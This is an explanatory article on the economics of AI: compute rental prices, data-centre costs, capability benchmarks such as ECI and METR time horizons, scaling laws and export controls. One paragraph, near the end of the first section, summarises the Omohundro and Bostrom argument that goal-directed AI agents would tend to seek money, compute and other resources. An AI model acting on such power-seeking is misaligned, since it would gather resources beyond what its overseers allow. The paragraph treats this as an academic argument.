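# Exchange Rates Among Money, Compute and AI Capability

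## What is an exchange rate among money, compute and AI capability?

AI developers spend money on computing power, known as compute, use it to build and run models, and sell what the models can do. An exchange rate between two of these resources is the amount of one that an actor gets for a unit of the other, such as operations per dollar or dollars of revenue per task. Capability means what a model can do, whether judged by test scores, the length of the tasks it completes or what people pay for it.

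The term "exchange rate" comes from currency markets and fits only in part. Someone who changes dollars into euros can change them back the same afternoon at nearly the same rate, but someone who buys chips for compute can usually resell them only at a loss. Using compute to produce capability is irreversible, because nobody can recover the operations used to train a model. Capability brings in money only if somebody wants the work it can do.

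### From a million dollars to a model and back

A hypothetical small company, with figures invented to show the arithmetic, has $1 million and wants to sell software for checking contracts. It rents H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at $2.50 per chip-hour, which gives it 400,000 chip-hours. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. A well-run job might reach 40% of that, at which rate the $1 million would buy about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Analysts measure fleets of mixed chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. This measure ignores memory and networking, which also affect real speed.

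The company uses 300,000 chip-hours for training, the computation that produces a model, and keeps 100,000 for inference, the computation that runs each time somebody uses the model. Suppose one chip-hour of inference checks ten contracts and customers pay $1.50 for each. If a million contracts come in, the company receives $1.5 million and spends $1 million. If only 200,000 come in, the same model and chips bring in $300,000, and the company spends $750,000 on training and $50,000 on inference.

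Developers can also buy capability at inference. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes "inference-time scaling", in which a model uses more computation on intermediate steps before it answers. It reports particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Developers pay for this extra computation with each answer, whereas they pay for training once, in advance.

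The final training run is only part of the cost of making a model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly feed a public product. Dividing capability by the cost of final runs alone could therefore make the exchange rate look ten times better than it is.

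Chips are a stock, and the chip-hours they supply are a flow. Running 46 H100s without a break for a year supplies about 400,000 chip-hours, but any hours the chips sit idle are lost because they can't be stored. Buying chips is capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets. The biggest buyers include the hyperscalers, the few companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that own very large data centres. An owner pays for the chips up front, then for power and staff, and bears the risk that newer chips will make the old ones worth less. A renter avoids that risk but pays the owner's margin, and may find no chips available when demand is high. Companies often report their revenue as run-rate revenue, which is a recent month or quarter multiplied up to a full year, and this can overstate the year's revenue if that period was unusually good.

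The contract company could skip training and use somebody else's model. It could pay for access through an API, an interface to a model running on the seller's computers. Sellers usually charge by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes, which is a little shorter than a word. Or the company could download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may copy and run, and pay only for inference.

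### Measuring capability

Everybody agrees on what a dollar is and, near enough, on what a FLOP is. For capability there are several rulers, and they disagree.

The research group Epoch AI merges scores from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, which resembles a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model *m* on a benchmark *b* is

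$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI), $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the scores alone, with no information about compute or release dates. The slope governs how much a gain in the index shows up on a given test. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A rise in ECI from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

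Epoch AI set the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and it says absolute scores are meaningless by themselves. If it had chosen 30 and 50 instead, GPT-5 would score 67% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than 15% higher, even though the models would be the same. Dividing a model's total score by dollars to get "ECI points per dollar" is therefore meaningless, and only differences between models' scores are informative.

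A single number also hides a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the general index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software benchmarks alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167, so a firm choosing a coding model by the general index would have picked the weaker one. Developers can also tune models to the tests, and the tests favour work that is easy to grade. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models Epoch's own recurring jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the leading models scored 65% on average. In a later round, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the top two on the ECI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

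METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their capability in human time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks in software, machine learning and security, mostly by timing them, then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve of its success rate against human time. A two-hour horizon refers to the human's time, not the model's running time. The tasks are self-contained, so the fair comparison is with a freelancer new to the project, and a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do whatever an employee does in two hours.

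Time horizons are measured in minutes and have a true zero, so ratios between them make sense. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports horizons from under 4 minutes for the GPT-4 of early 2023 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. But the results depend on which tasks METR uses. When it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, GPT-5's horizon went from 138 to 214 minutes. An exchange rate calculated as horizon divided by training cost would have improved by 55% for GPT-5, although the model and its cost were the same. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the rest take.

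The uncertainty is greatest for the most capable models, because few tasks are hard enough to test them. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and METR later warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), partly addressed this problem. It added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving on tasks where a computer can check the answer. They did worse on work that needs judgement, such as designing evaluations, and METR's staff found none of their designs useful.

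How far time horizons measured on benchmarks carry over to ordinary work is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with task lengths inside two AI developers. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. However, Naam inferred the benchmark-based horizons from ECI scores, so some of the gap may come from that inference. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI figures that depend less on conversion, which OpenAI presents in its own *Research acceleration* (2026). These success rates vary too much across kinds of work for a single horizon to describe them. Agents complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, and fail 75% of complex inference-coding tasks.

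That leaves market price, which is already in dollars. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that for practical purposes one could define broad capability by its economic value. But it is difficult to decide which unit to price. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, citing the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that the model wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median system on one set of tests, at an average of $26.54 and 45 minutes per task. Comparing prices per token would miss both the length of the answers and the wait.

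Price also moves for reasons unrelated to what a model can do. If a rival gives away a model of similar quality, the seller has to charge less for the same product. A model that its developer keeps for internal research has no market price. The same work is also worth different amounts to different buyers. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. They chose domains such as chip design and trading for their own benchmark because the strongest models matter most there.

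Better tests would narrow these disagreements but not end them. *AI Measurement Science*, from a Stanford laboratory, argues that developers design benchmarks without formal notions of validity, reliability or calibration. That criticism is fair, though the ECI's statistical method partly answers it. Still, capability covers many abilities, and someone has to choose how to weight them in any single figure. Whether compute appears to bring diminishing returns also depends on the measure. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If each doubling of compute added 5 points, every further 5 points would take twice as much additional compute as the last, which looks like steeply diminishing returns. But the time horizon would double each time compute doubled, which shows no diminishing returns.

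### Average rates, marginal rates and elasticity

Suppose the contract company measures capability by time horizon. Its $750,000 of training produces a model with a horizon of 60 minutes on legal work, and $1.5 million would have produced one with a horizon of 85 minutes. The average rate is total capability divided by total spending, which is 60 minutes for $0.75 million, or 80 minutes per million dollars. The marginal rate is the capability added per additional dollar. The second $750,000 adds 25 minutes, or about 33 minutes per million dollars. A manager who used the average rate to predict the gain from that second $750,000 would expect 60 more minutes and get 25.

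For the seller, the gap is reversed, with marginal cost below average cost. One more contract costs the company 25 cents of inference, while the average cost per contract, including training, is $1 at a million contracts and $4 at 200,000. A company needs the average cost to decide whether to enter the business, but once the model exists, it can use the marginal cost to decide whether to take another customer.

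An elasticity puts such a rate in percentages, so that it no longer depends on the units of either side. It is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another, with other inputs held fixed:

- Training compute rises by 10%, from 300,000 to 330,000 chip-hours.
- The horizon rises by 5%, from 60 to 63 minutes, so the elasticity is 5% ÷ 10% = 0.5.

The elasticity is also the marginal rate divided by the average rate. Here the extra $75,000 buys 3 minutes, or 40 minutes per million dollars, which is half the average of 80. An elasticity below 1 means each further dollar buys less than the average dollar so far. Percentages of an ECI score are meaningless because the index's zero is arbitrary, so Cunningham and colleagues use the effect of one additional index point.

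Elasticities multiply along a chain. If 10% more money buys 10% more compute, which lengthens the horizon by 5%, which brings in 6% more revenue, then the elasticity of revenue to money is 1 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues use products of this kind to describe AI that speeds up its own development. In their account, the size of the product determines whether growth can accelerate without more outside inputs. None of these elasticities is fixed. Researchers estimate the link from compute to capability partly through scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and training compute. That link shifts whenever algorithmic efficiency rises, meaning that developers can reach the same capability with less training compute.

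### Why the rates matter to arguments about power

Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), argue that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same resources. Money, matter, energy and computing power would help both an agent that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to make paperclips, because each can turn them into whatever its goal requires. Even at a poor conversion rate, more resources usually give an agent more options. But how strongly an agent should pursue a resource, and how much power an actor gains by holding it, depends on what it can be exchanged for, how quickly, and whether anyone will trade. If money could always be turned into compute, and compute into capability, an actor with a lot of money would soon have a lot of all three. If the next dollar buys much less than the last, or sellers have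 no chips left, even an actor with a fortune may be unable to turn it into capability.

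## How much compute does a dollar buy, and why has the price risen?

In October 2025 a dollar bought about 35 minutes on an H100 GPU (graphics processing unit) under a one-year contract. By March 2026 it bought about 26 minutes, because the price had risen from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour. At 40% of the chip's peak speed, the compute a dollar bought fell from about 8.5 × 10^17 FLOP to 6.1 × 10^17. The prices come from *The Great GPU Shortage*, for which SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, surveyed buyers and sellers. Rental prices had been falling for more than two years, and most observers expected newer chips to push them down further.

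### What a chip-hour costs to supply

Anyone who rents out chips has to recover the cost of a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre typically costs $44 billion to build and equip for each gigawatt of server power. Of that, $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion is for the building, its electrical and cooling equipment, labour and land.

To turn these one-off costs into yearly ones, Epoch AI multiplies them by a capital recovery factor. This is the share of the purchase price that an owner must earn each year to get the money back, with a return, over the asset's life. For an asset that lasts *n* years and investors who require a yearly return *r*, it is

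$$\frac{r(1+r)^n}{(1+r)^n-1}$$

Epoch uses 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. Its model describes a one-gigawatt site that a US hyperscaler owns and fills with Nvidia GB200s. These chips belong to the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's. The total cost is $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt.

Electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year in the model, or 7% of the site's total annual cost. This assumes that the servers run at 71% of capacity, that cooling and other overheads add 14% to the power they draw, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents. The useful life of the hardware affects the total far more than electricity does. The site would cost about $13 billion a year if its hardware lasted three years, and $7 billion if it lasted seven.

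The figures for a real site are similar. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes a data centre in Indiana that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. In October 2026 the data centre had an estimated 818,000 H100-equivalents and 1,037 megawatts of server power, and had cost $39.3 billion.

- Capital per H100-equivalent is $39.3 billion ÷ 818,000, or about $48,000.
- Five years contain 43,800 hours, so capital costs $1.10 an hour.
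- Each H100-equivalent draws about 1.27 kilowatts. On the assumptions in Epoch's model, electricity adds 9 cents an hour.

This gives $1.19 before maintenance, staff, taxes and any return to investors. Applying Epoch's full $8.5 million per megawatt to the site gives $1.23. The two figures are close because the five-year calculation leaves out the return on capital, which lowers the result, but writes off the buildings much too fast, which raises it.

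New Carlisle runs on Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designs, so Amazon avoids Nvidia's profit margin. Actual H100s cost more. An earlier version of Epoch's model, built around H100 servers, gave a cost of $10.8 million per megawatt per year. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so a megawatt can power about 780 chips, at roughly $1.57 per chip per hour.

The rental price is well above that, at $2.74 an hour in a mid-October index of transactions at neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Idle time explains some of the gap, since a provider that sells only 80% of its hours must charge $1.97 to recover $1.57 in hourly costs. Neoclouds also tend to pay more than Amazon to borrow. Much of the rest is probably profit that the shortage allows. At the October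 2025 price of $1.70, the same provider would have lost money on a newly bought H100, but it would still have rented out the ones it already had, because switching a chip off saves little besides electricity.

### One chip, many prices

Renters can buy chip-hours in several ways. On-demand customers pay a posted hourly price and can stop at any time. Spot customers rent leftover capacity at a fluctuating price, and the provider can usually reclaim it at short notice. Most spending is through private contracts. Smaller AI companies typically sign for one to three years, while the leading laboratories sign for four or five years and take 50 megawatts or more at a time.

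SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* accompanies a history of H100 prices in dollars per hour. The ranges cover the middle half of the prices the firm collected. The index averages prices from many sellers and gives the most weight to hyperscalers.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | 2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
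| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

The composite index hardly moved between October 2025 and March 2026 despite the shortage, while the midpoint of the one-year contract range rose by 38%. SemiAnalysis explains that on-demand sellers rarely change their prices, so when demand grows, their chips sell out before prices rise. Contract prices react sooner because buyers and sellers negotiate each deal. SemiAnalysis has a stake in this market because it sells price data and helps arrange rentals, but its survey covers more than 100 participants.

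Price data from autumn 2026 are less consistent. Nebius, a neocloud, raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia models by between 17% and 21% from 1 October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). Later that month, H100 transactions averaged $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Prices then showed signs of falling. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. On 30 November, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11.

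Those rents are several times what other customers pay for similar chips, and the length of the commitment accounts for much of the difference. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares yearly prices per megawatt across contracts. A megawatt powers about 480 of Nvidia's GB300s, a later Blackwell chip, according to SemiAnalysis's figures for large clusters. The last column below uses that ratio and is only a rough guide, because the contracts cover different chips and do not all measure megawatts the same way.

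| Commitment | Contracts | Price per megawatt-year | Price per GB300-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | CoreWeave's short contracts | About $40 million | About $9.50 |
| Three years | IREN's recent contracts | Over $20 million | Over $4.80 |
| Five years | IREN with Microsoft and with Nvidia; Nscale's average | $9.7–18.7 million | $2.30–4.40 |

Cape Fear estimates that building a megawatt costs $8.6–11.4 million a year when spread over five years. The cheapest five-year contract therefore barely covers construction, while a short one brings in about four times as much. A provider may still prefer a five-year contract because, as SemiAnalysis points out, it can borrow cheaply against the contract, match the loan to its length and pass the risk of changing rents to the customer. Some of the low prices may also come from deals struck before the market tightened.

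Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a one-gigawatt site costs about $50 billion to build, and has assumed revenue of $40 billion a year. At that rate, the site would pay for itself in 15 months, before running costs. At five-year contract prices, it would take 2.7 to 5.2 years. Huang's revenue figure matches what CoreWeave charges customers who commit for a few months, but an owner can't count on renewing at that price for the life of the chips.

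### Why an old chip can gain value

A chip is worth the rent it will earn over the rest of its life, less the cost of running it. If the owner of an H100 with three years left expects rents of $1.70, $1.30 and $1.00 an hour in successive years, the chip will bring in about $35,000. If the owner can soon afterwards sign a three-year contract at $2.35 an hour instead, it will bring in about $62,000, which makes the chip worth far more even though it is a little older and no faster.

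In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 rental contracts at the same rates they had agreed two or three years before, in some cases until 2028. Six months earlier, financial analysts had been criticising companies for assuming their chips would last six years.

Newer chips produce compute more cheaply, which would normally lower the rent on older chips such as the H100, but they don't have that effect when nobody can get them. H100s are also the best value for some training jobs, although the largest models run best on racks of Blackwell chips. And when a better open-weight model comes out, an H100 can run it and produce more valuable work per hour than before.

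The laboratories made the shortage worse for everyone else by renewing their H100 contracts while they waited for larger Blackwell clusters, which kept the H100s off the market. When SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or H200s, a modest order, half the providers it asked had sold out.

### Why supply responds slowly to price

Demand rose quickly in early 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes this to AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, to image and video generation, and to wider use of open-weight models. Nobody could add much supply within a few months, so even a small shortfall could raise the price a lot. For example, if customers want 20% more chip-hours than exist and the price elasticity of demand is −0.5, the price has to rise by 44% before demand matches supply. These numbers are illustrative, but SemiAnalysis does describe demand as relatively inelastic because, it says,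 AI tools return five to ten times what they cost. That ratio is the firm's own view and surely doesn't hold for every customer.

An AI chip needs logic circuits, which do the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies them with data. Manufacturers join the two through advanced packaging. A shortage of logic, memory or packaging limits the number of finished chips. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, treat high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck and forecast chip production from expected memory shipments. SemiAnalysis also reports tight supply of the most advanced logic from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for Nvidia and others.

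Ordinary memory also became scarce. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common kinds were on track to reach about four and five times their levels of a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Data-centre operators then expected lower returns on new clusters, and some delayed or abandoned them. The boom in demand for compute had made parts so expensive that it held back new supply for a while. Operators who feared further price increases also ordered early, which tightened the market again.

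Power is another constraint. Thirty gigawatts would be about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Even within the United States, developers favour states such as Texas, where plentiful natural gas and fewer regulatory hurdles make it easier to bring gigawatts to a single place. Electricity is only a small part of the cost of a chip-hour, but a site can't supply any chip-hours without a large enough power connection. Construction also takes time, and by early spring providers had booked out all the capacity due before August or September 2026.

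Supply has nevertheless grown much faster than in almost any other industry. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity must eventually slow to the same rate, because recent sales come to make up most of the total.

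Much of this growth comes from faster chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Rental prices can rise even while compute gets cheaper to build, and plans for New Carlisle suggest that it is still getting cheaper. Epoch projects that the next expansion there will add 928,000 H100-equivalents for $33.6 billion, or about $36,000 each, compared with $48,000 for those already there.

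### Demand for tokens and the capacity to serve them

How long the shortage lasts depends on whether demand keeps outgrowing this supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tried to compare the two in tokens per second. For supply, it calculated how fast Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open-weight model, could run on all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Together, these 3.4 million chips provide about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

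The calculation depends on memory as well as arithmetic. Each time a model generates a token, the chips must read its parameters from memory. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 GB200s can move 576 terabytes a second, so reading them all once takes about 0.9 milliseconds, whether the chips are generating the next token for one user or for several hundred at once. Serving many users together therefore cuts the cost per token, up to the point where arithmetic becomes the limit. Long inputs reduce the benefit, because the chips must also store and reread data about everything each user has sent.

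Epoch adjusted its theoretical speeds to fit 111 real test runs. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second. This fell to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical of coding agents, and to 500 million with 128,000. The same hardware therefore has forty times as much capacity for short requests as for very long ones.

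Demand was harder to estimate. Epoch assumed that every software engineer who uses AI daily would use it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple, and estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. We can't tell from this range whether demand had already passed capacity, because it overlaps too much with the supply estimates. The growth rates differ more clearly. Tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, had been growing about tenfold a year, while Epoch expected capacity for a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year.

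A tenfold rise in tokens does not necessarily mean a tenfold rise in the need for compute. Epoch does not know how many of the tokens come from small models, which need far fewer chips per token. Some of the growth also reflects customers buying more because tokens became cheaper during the period. Better software lets small models do work that used to need large ones, but it also makes new uses worthwhile, so it could raise or lower the overall demand for compute.

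Epoch's later work suggests a better outlook for the supply of compute for agents. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) measured capacity for agentic work using an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. This capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6 times. If capacity began at five times demand and demand grew tenfold a year, demand would catch up in about 25 months at this rate, compared with about 18 months if capacity grew 3.4 times a year.

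### What happens when the price doesn't rise enough

A seller with more customers than chips can raise the price, but many sellers ration in other ways. On-demand providers kept their posted prices and sold out. SemiAnalysis reports that neoclouds began to choose among customers, asking for longer contracts and larger advance payments. Some large neoclouds stopped renting out single servers. Customers with spare capacity sublet parts of their clusters. Customers on the spot market could still get chips if they paid enough, and they were competing to rent Nvidia's B200s from Amazon at $14 an hour.

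AI developers also ration compute. Most of their subscriptions have kept the same monthly price, so they can't charge more when demand is high. Anthropic instead reduced its users' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to work at other times. A subscriber who gets less for the same fee is in effect paying a higher price, though the increase wouldn't appear in any price index.

Anthropic also uses a competitor's compute. Epoch AI lists it as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre with 200,000 H100-equivalents that belongs to SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI. At the October price of $2.74 an hour, that capacity would rent for about $4.8 billion a year. SpaceX probably charges more. HSBC, cited by Cape Fear Advisors, estimates that SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google bring in $22 million to $50 million a year per megawatt. If the chips were all GB300s, that would be $5.20 to $11.90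 per chip-hour.

These figures are better read as an upper bound for Colossus 1, which opened in 2024, before the GB300 existed. Older chips draw less power, so a megawatt runs more of them and the same rent works out lower per chip. The price also covers the customer's right to end the deal at ninety days' notice after an initial period. That right soon proved useful, as Anthropic was handing chips back by the end of November 2026, according to Parekh.

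Other developers also seem to have committed to too much compute. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that, according to brokers, some AI start-ups had more servers than they could use. These cases show how quickly the scarcest part of the market can loosen when customers are free to return what they rented, but they don't yet amount to a general glut. Even after its cut, SpaceX's asking price for a Blackwell chip was about $11, which is more than CoreWeave's short-term contracts imply and several times the five-year price.

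### Buyers whose money buys less

These prices apply only where the seller is allowed to sell. US export controls restrict which advanced chips companies may supply to China, so a Chinese buyer with the same budget as an American one can't fill a data centre with the same hardware.

Data centres are cheaper to build in China, but hardware is the larger expense. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400-megawatt data centre, without the computing hardware, would cost about $2.4 billion to construct there and $4 billion in the United States. At Epoch's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, the hardware would cost another $12 billion. If Chinese chips cost 13% more for the same amount of compute, that would cancel out the $1.6 billion saved on construction. ChinaTalk judges hardware to be the biggest American advantage, because export controls leave Chinese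 data centres with less efficient chips.

Chinese companies build large sites with their own chips, but not on the American scale. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes for itself. Export controls and enormous spending by American companies have both contributed to this gap.

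Some buyers get around the rules by smuggling chips. Trade data suggest that $3 billion worth entered China this way through Malaysia (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), which is less than a tenth of what New Carlisle alone has cost. Smuggled chips are likely to be poor value, because the buyer has to pay middlemen, risks losing the shipment and can't easily get support from Nvidia.

Chinese developers have had the simpler option of renting Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Southeast Asia and using them remotely. By late November 2026 new curbs were closing off that route too. Parekh expects the curbs to free some chips for American laboratories in the short term, which would make compute cheaper for those laboratories by excluding Chinese buyers.

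## How much capability does more training compute buy?

At $2.50 a chip-hour, $1 million buys about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Researchers can forecast quite accurately how much that compute will improve a model's ability to predict the next token of a text, but this is a narrow skill. They are far less certain how much it will add to what the model can do for a customer.

Models learn to predict text in pretraining, the first stage of training. Researchers measure a model's error as the loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Some developers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss, so log-perplexity is another name for loss.

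### The scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports that, across models of many sizes, loss fell as a power law as model size, data or compute grew. With a well-chosen model size, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so doubling compute cut loss by about 3.4%. A power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic (Weng, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, 2026).

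The 2020 paper also advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. For ten times the compute, it recommended a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in about equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which used roughly the same compute but was four times larger and trained on about a fifth as much text.

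Their formula for the loss is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and finite data. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, since each parameter needs roughly two operations per token to make a prediction and four to learn from the error.

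*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the data from one of the original plots and found that the published constants fitted the data badly. Those constants also implied using several times more text per parameter than Hoffmann's team had used to train Chinchilla. The re-fit agrees with Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

| Fit | *E* | *A* | *α* | *B* | *β* |
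|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

### A hundred times more compute

For a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest when making the model slightly larger would reduce the loss by exactly as much as the matching cut in training text would raise it. With the re-fitted constants, the best model size *N* grows as compute to the power 0.51, and the best amount of training text *D* grows as compute to the power 0.49.

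- With 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the best choice is 74 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The loss is 1.817 + 0.156 = 1.973.
- With 6 × 10^25 FLOP, it is 780 billion parameters and 12.8 trillion tokens. The loss is 1.817 + 0.069 = 1.886.

Training with 100 times the compute removes 56% of the loss that training can remove, but only 4% of the total loss. The typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives to the right token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%.

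Equal steps down in loss get steadily more expensive:

| Loss | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of previous row | Cost at $2.50 a chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.973 | 6 × 10^23 | – | $1 million |
| 1.933 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 5 | $5 million |
| 1.893 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 11 | $56 million |
| 1.853 | 2.2 × 10^27 | 66 | $3.7 billion |

The multiple grows because the loss is approaching its floor. The last row is a long extrapolation, since the largest models used for the fit had about 16 billion parameters. It is too unreliable to justify a $3.7 billion budget.

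That row also calls for about 74 trillion tokens. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion) and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Developers can stretch the stock by reusing text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that showing a model the same text up to four times worked almost as well as new text, after which the benefit faded. Developers can also use better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimate that better data improved small models between 2019 and 2025 as much as 12 times the compute would have. A shortage of text therefore makes further scaling more expensive before it makes it impossible, though Bengio and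 colleagues still count data among the bottlenecks that could slow progress before 2030.

### Lower loss is not yet capability

Loss is an average over every token, so a given fall could come from better punctuation or better algebra, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

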